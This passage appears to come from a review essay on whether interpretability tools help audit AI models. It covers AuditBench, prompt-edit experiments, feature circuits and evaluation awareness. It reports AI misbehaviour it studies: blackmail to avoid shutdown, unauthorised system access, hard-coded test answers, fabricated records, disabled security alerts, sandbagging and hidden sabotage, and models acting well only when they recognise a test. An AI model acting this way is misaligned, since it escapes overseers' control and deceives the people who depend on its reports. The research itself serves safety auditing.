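| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work without using the model's internals. They make the model produce text outside its usual role as an assistant, where its training to keep the secret is less effective. Without a second model to write varied prompts, these tools did no better than chat alone.

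Five of the tools used the model's internals: sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering, activation oracles and the logit lens. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and the logit lens turns the activations of a middle layer into token predictions. These tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. They made almost no difference on models with the weaker training that had learned from conversations. On models with the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

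Sparse autoencoders helped in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation only when asked about specific legislation. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, whose features for AI governance led it to ask about policy. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two prompting tools.

In another case, the autoencoder's output was correct but the agent failed to act on it. The audited model hard-coded test answers, and the autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, but never checked for hard-coding. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and think it may narrow as agents improve.

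They also point out that training a model on one narrow behaviour tends to leave traces that are unusually easy to read. If so, the benchmark may overstate how well interpretability tools work. It also cannot measure false alarms, because every model in it has a hidden behaviour and the agent has ten guesses. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind game in which auditors could not reliably distinguish harmless models from those that hid their abilities.

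None of the AuditBench tools traces a circuit, so the results don't show whether attribution graphs would have helped. They do set well-designed prompting as the baseline that the graphs would have to beat in any test.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

In *Would this change your answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested interpretability tools on behaviours that had arisen naturally. Their program runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and flags responses that look odd. An AI agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.

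For example, Gemma-3-27B misinterpreted a line of code that generates a random number. The function's parameters were called "max" and "min", and the model gave the range as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30, so the original names had caused the misinterpretation.

These experiments supply questions with known answers. A second AI agent, the predictor, sees the original transcript and predicts whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. The right answer is "yes" if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points and "no" if it changed it by at most 15. Some predictors can also consult an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder, or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words.

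None of the three tools improved predictions over reading the transcript alone. This was true for both main target models, whether the predictor was Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 adjust the prompts and settings for each tool overnight, but this did not help. The tools' readings did affect the predictions, but the misleading readings cancelled out the helpful ones.

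When Karvonen and colleagues analysed the failures, they found that the tools' output almost always mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. Among claims whose edit did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder produced an explicit causal statement for only 0.6%. A circuit is a claim about this kind of connection, so an attribution graph might do better, but they did not try one. They also excluded activation patching and steering, because a predictor that can intervene on the model could come close to running the experiment itself.

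Prompt edits are also a strong alternative to circuits. A complete investigation cost about $1–2 and needed no access to the model's internals. The edit doesn't show how Gemma's layers turn the name "max" into a wrong range, but it gives a tested answer to a developer who only wants to know what triggers the error.

### Choosing between features that look alike

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), a collection of preliminary results, describes a case where circuit connections helped with an audit. Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the text that activates it and the tokens it promotes, but two features that look the same by these measures can have different effects. When Anthropic's researchers asked a model the colour of grass, two features for "green" were active, but only one of them changed the answer when inhibited, from green to red.

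The difference was in which later features each one connects to. The researchers found these by ranking connections by weight, adjusted for how the features activate together on ordinary text. The feature that had no effect connected to features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes. When the researchers instead asked for the hex value of green and inhibited this feature, the model gave the code for blue.

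They then tested whether this information helps in general. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in ten groups of three to five similar features to identify the one in each group whose inhibition would change the answer. The researchers scored its rankings from 0, with the right feature always first, to 1, with the right feature always last, so guessing would average 0.5. The model scored 0.446 with the usual descriptions and improved to 0.355 with the connections added. In a group of five, that would move the right feature from an average position of 2.8 to 2.4.

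In the audit example's fictional scenario, Claude Haiku 4.5 learns that someone is about to shut it down and could blackmail that person to prevent it. The model generally recognises this as a test and refuses. The researchers wanted to know whether any of several features related to desperation could push the model into blackmail. Only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation, while the others led to features for discussing it. Amplifying that one made the model commit blackmail, and amplifying the others had no effect.

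The researchers used the connections to identify a feature worth monitoring. They had to amplify the feature artificially, so the connections did not show that it would become active in a real situation. Anthropic asks readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

### Explaining an incident

Auditors now have real incidents to explain. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Days later the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet in one of its own tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames operational security failures and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

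Investigations of a model's behavior often depend on knowing what it was "thinking" when it acted, or which part of its context drove the decision. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, calls these natural questions for interpretability. An attribution graph can address them in principle, because the analyst has the transcript and can trace the computation behind a chosen token. Anthropic tried such graphs when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6.

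An AI agent may produce many thousands of tokens before it does something wrong. A graph explains only one token, so the analyst first has to find where the agent made the decision. The transcript alone may explain the error. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that switched off security alerts because it thought a user's instruction not to send Slack messages also applied to monitoring notifications. A circuit could help test such an explanation if there were reason to think that the model's stated reasons were not its real ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, said it had added numbers by the schoolbook method when it had used a different one.

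### Showing that a danger is absent

Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of safety if the model recognises that it is being tested. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

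This is one of the clearest cases of interpretability changing the result of a safety assessment, and it did not involve a circuit. Google DeepMind reports that the best steering vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and that sparse autoencoders did no better. It also warns that steering can have side effects, so researchers have to check that the steering itself didn't cause the misbehaviour. AuditBench found such a side effect, as models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have.

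Awareness of testing can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI found that models which often reasoned about what a test was measuring respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model misbehaves more in real use than in tests.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's audit procedure by checking whether a person working with an automated auditing agent could recognise models trained to sabotage the company. The pair identified all three saboteurs and did not flag either of the two harmless models. Someone who knew that three of the five models were saboteurs would have had a one in ten chance of guessing which ones. The saboteurs were not trained to conceal what they were doing, so the result supports the claim that the audit would catch open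 sabotage, but not that it would catch hidden sabotage.

OpenAI describes three ways to measure alignment: fixed tests for known failures, monitoring during training and real use, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. None relies on reading the model's internals. OpenAI's auditing agents have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating records to replace lost ones. The company plans to make this kind of testing a core source of evidence for its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe.

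Model internals may soon play a larger role in audits. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger thezvi, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026. One, Goodfire, will place interpretability researchers inside the company to analyse model internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. Another, Apollo Research, will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of an earlier promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

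A circuit offers only limited support for a claim that a model lacks a dangerous behaviour, because disabling the circuit may leave other routes to that behaviour intact. Ruling those out would take a nearly complete account of the model.

### Full understanding or practical results

Much interpretability research long aimed for a complete account of how a network works. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still hoped for something like a brain scan for AI models. That December, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had turned away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and judges its methods by whether they help with measurable stand-ins, called proxy tasks, such as extracting a planted goal or predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. The team recommends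 trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting or steering, and developing complicated ones only if those fail.

Part of the reason was disappointment with sparse autoencoders, on which the team had spent much of 2024. It had measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations with few features. These measurements improved, but nobody knew how low the error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful. The team had also predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false in practical tests. Results were similarly poor for making models forget information. Google DeepMind concluded that autoencoders are good for discovering things nobody expected, but that researchers who already know what they are looking for do better to build a dataset for it.

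The team also sees persistent obstacles to full reverse-engineering. Superposition can spread across layers, feature dictionaries leave a persistent error, and self-repair makes the results of interventions hard to interpret. Modern models also reason at length and use tools over many steps, which adds to the difficulty. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) uses the steering of Sonnet 4.5 as his main example of how much researchers can achieve with only partial understanding. He went further in an interview with the podcast host Wiblin, saying that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead. In its own post, the team is milder, calling full reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and not asking everyone to stop pursuing it.

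*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that this standard will discourage work that aims at understanding. It argues that interpretability takes effort that prompting does not, so if both compete on the same metric, the methods that survive will be those that score best rather than those that explain the model. AuditBench lends this some support, because a method could teach researchers a great deal about a model and still score below a clever prompt. The objection is weaker against the test by Karvonen and colleagues, because predicting how a model will respond to a change is a fair test of understanding, and the tools did not help with it.

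A commenter on *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* makes a different objection, that the most important breakthroughs rarely come with a plan for how they will be useful. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the effects of their theories, and might have abandoned them if they had considered only plans that would produce results within ten years. Google DeepMind's reply is in effect that researchers can follow their curiosity for a limited time, but should then check their insights against an objective task. Its post suggests a limit of about two weeks, which may be too short for a theory that takes years to develop.

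The case for continuing the ambitious work is strongest when an auditor needs to rule something out. Partial tools find some faults, but a complete account of the model would also reveal those nobody had thought to look for. Goodfire thinks this goal has become more realistic. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, reports that Cammarata's essay extends his claim about readable neurons to most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Thezvi considers this an important advance but thinks much of the excitement was excessive. OpenAI is taking a different route to understanding models by working on sparse ones, though Google DeepMind sees no sign that sparse models will become cheap enough for frontier use.

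On 3 December 2026 Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's team had also changed its priorities substantially over the past year. The team had mainly tried to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This work includes, in particular, monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. The team also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

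Lindsey's reasons differ from Google DeepMind's. He puts more weight on the growing need for internal evidence than on past disappointments. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As models write out less of their reasoning, an auditor who reads only the transcript will miss more of it. Barez and colleagues agree that behavioural methods can miss serious failures such as deception, but say it isn't clear that current mechanistic methods can catch them.

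The practical standard allows circuit-level evidence. Google DeepMind accepts a mechanistic claim as a proxy task if it yields a falsifiable prediction, such as the effect of an intervention. OpenAI's bracket-counting circuit met a similar test, though only in a small research model.
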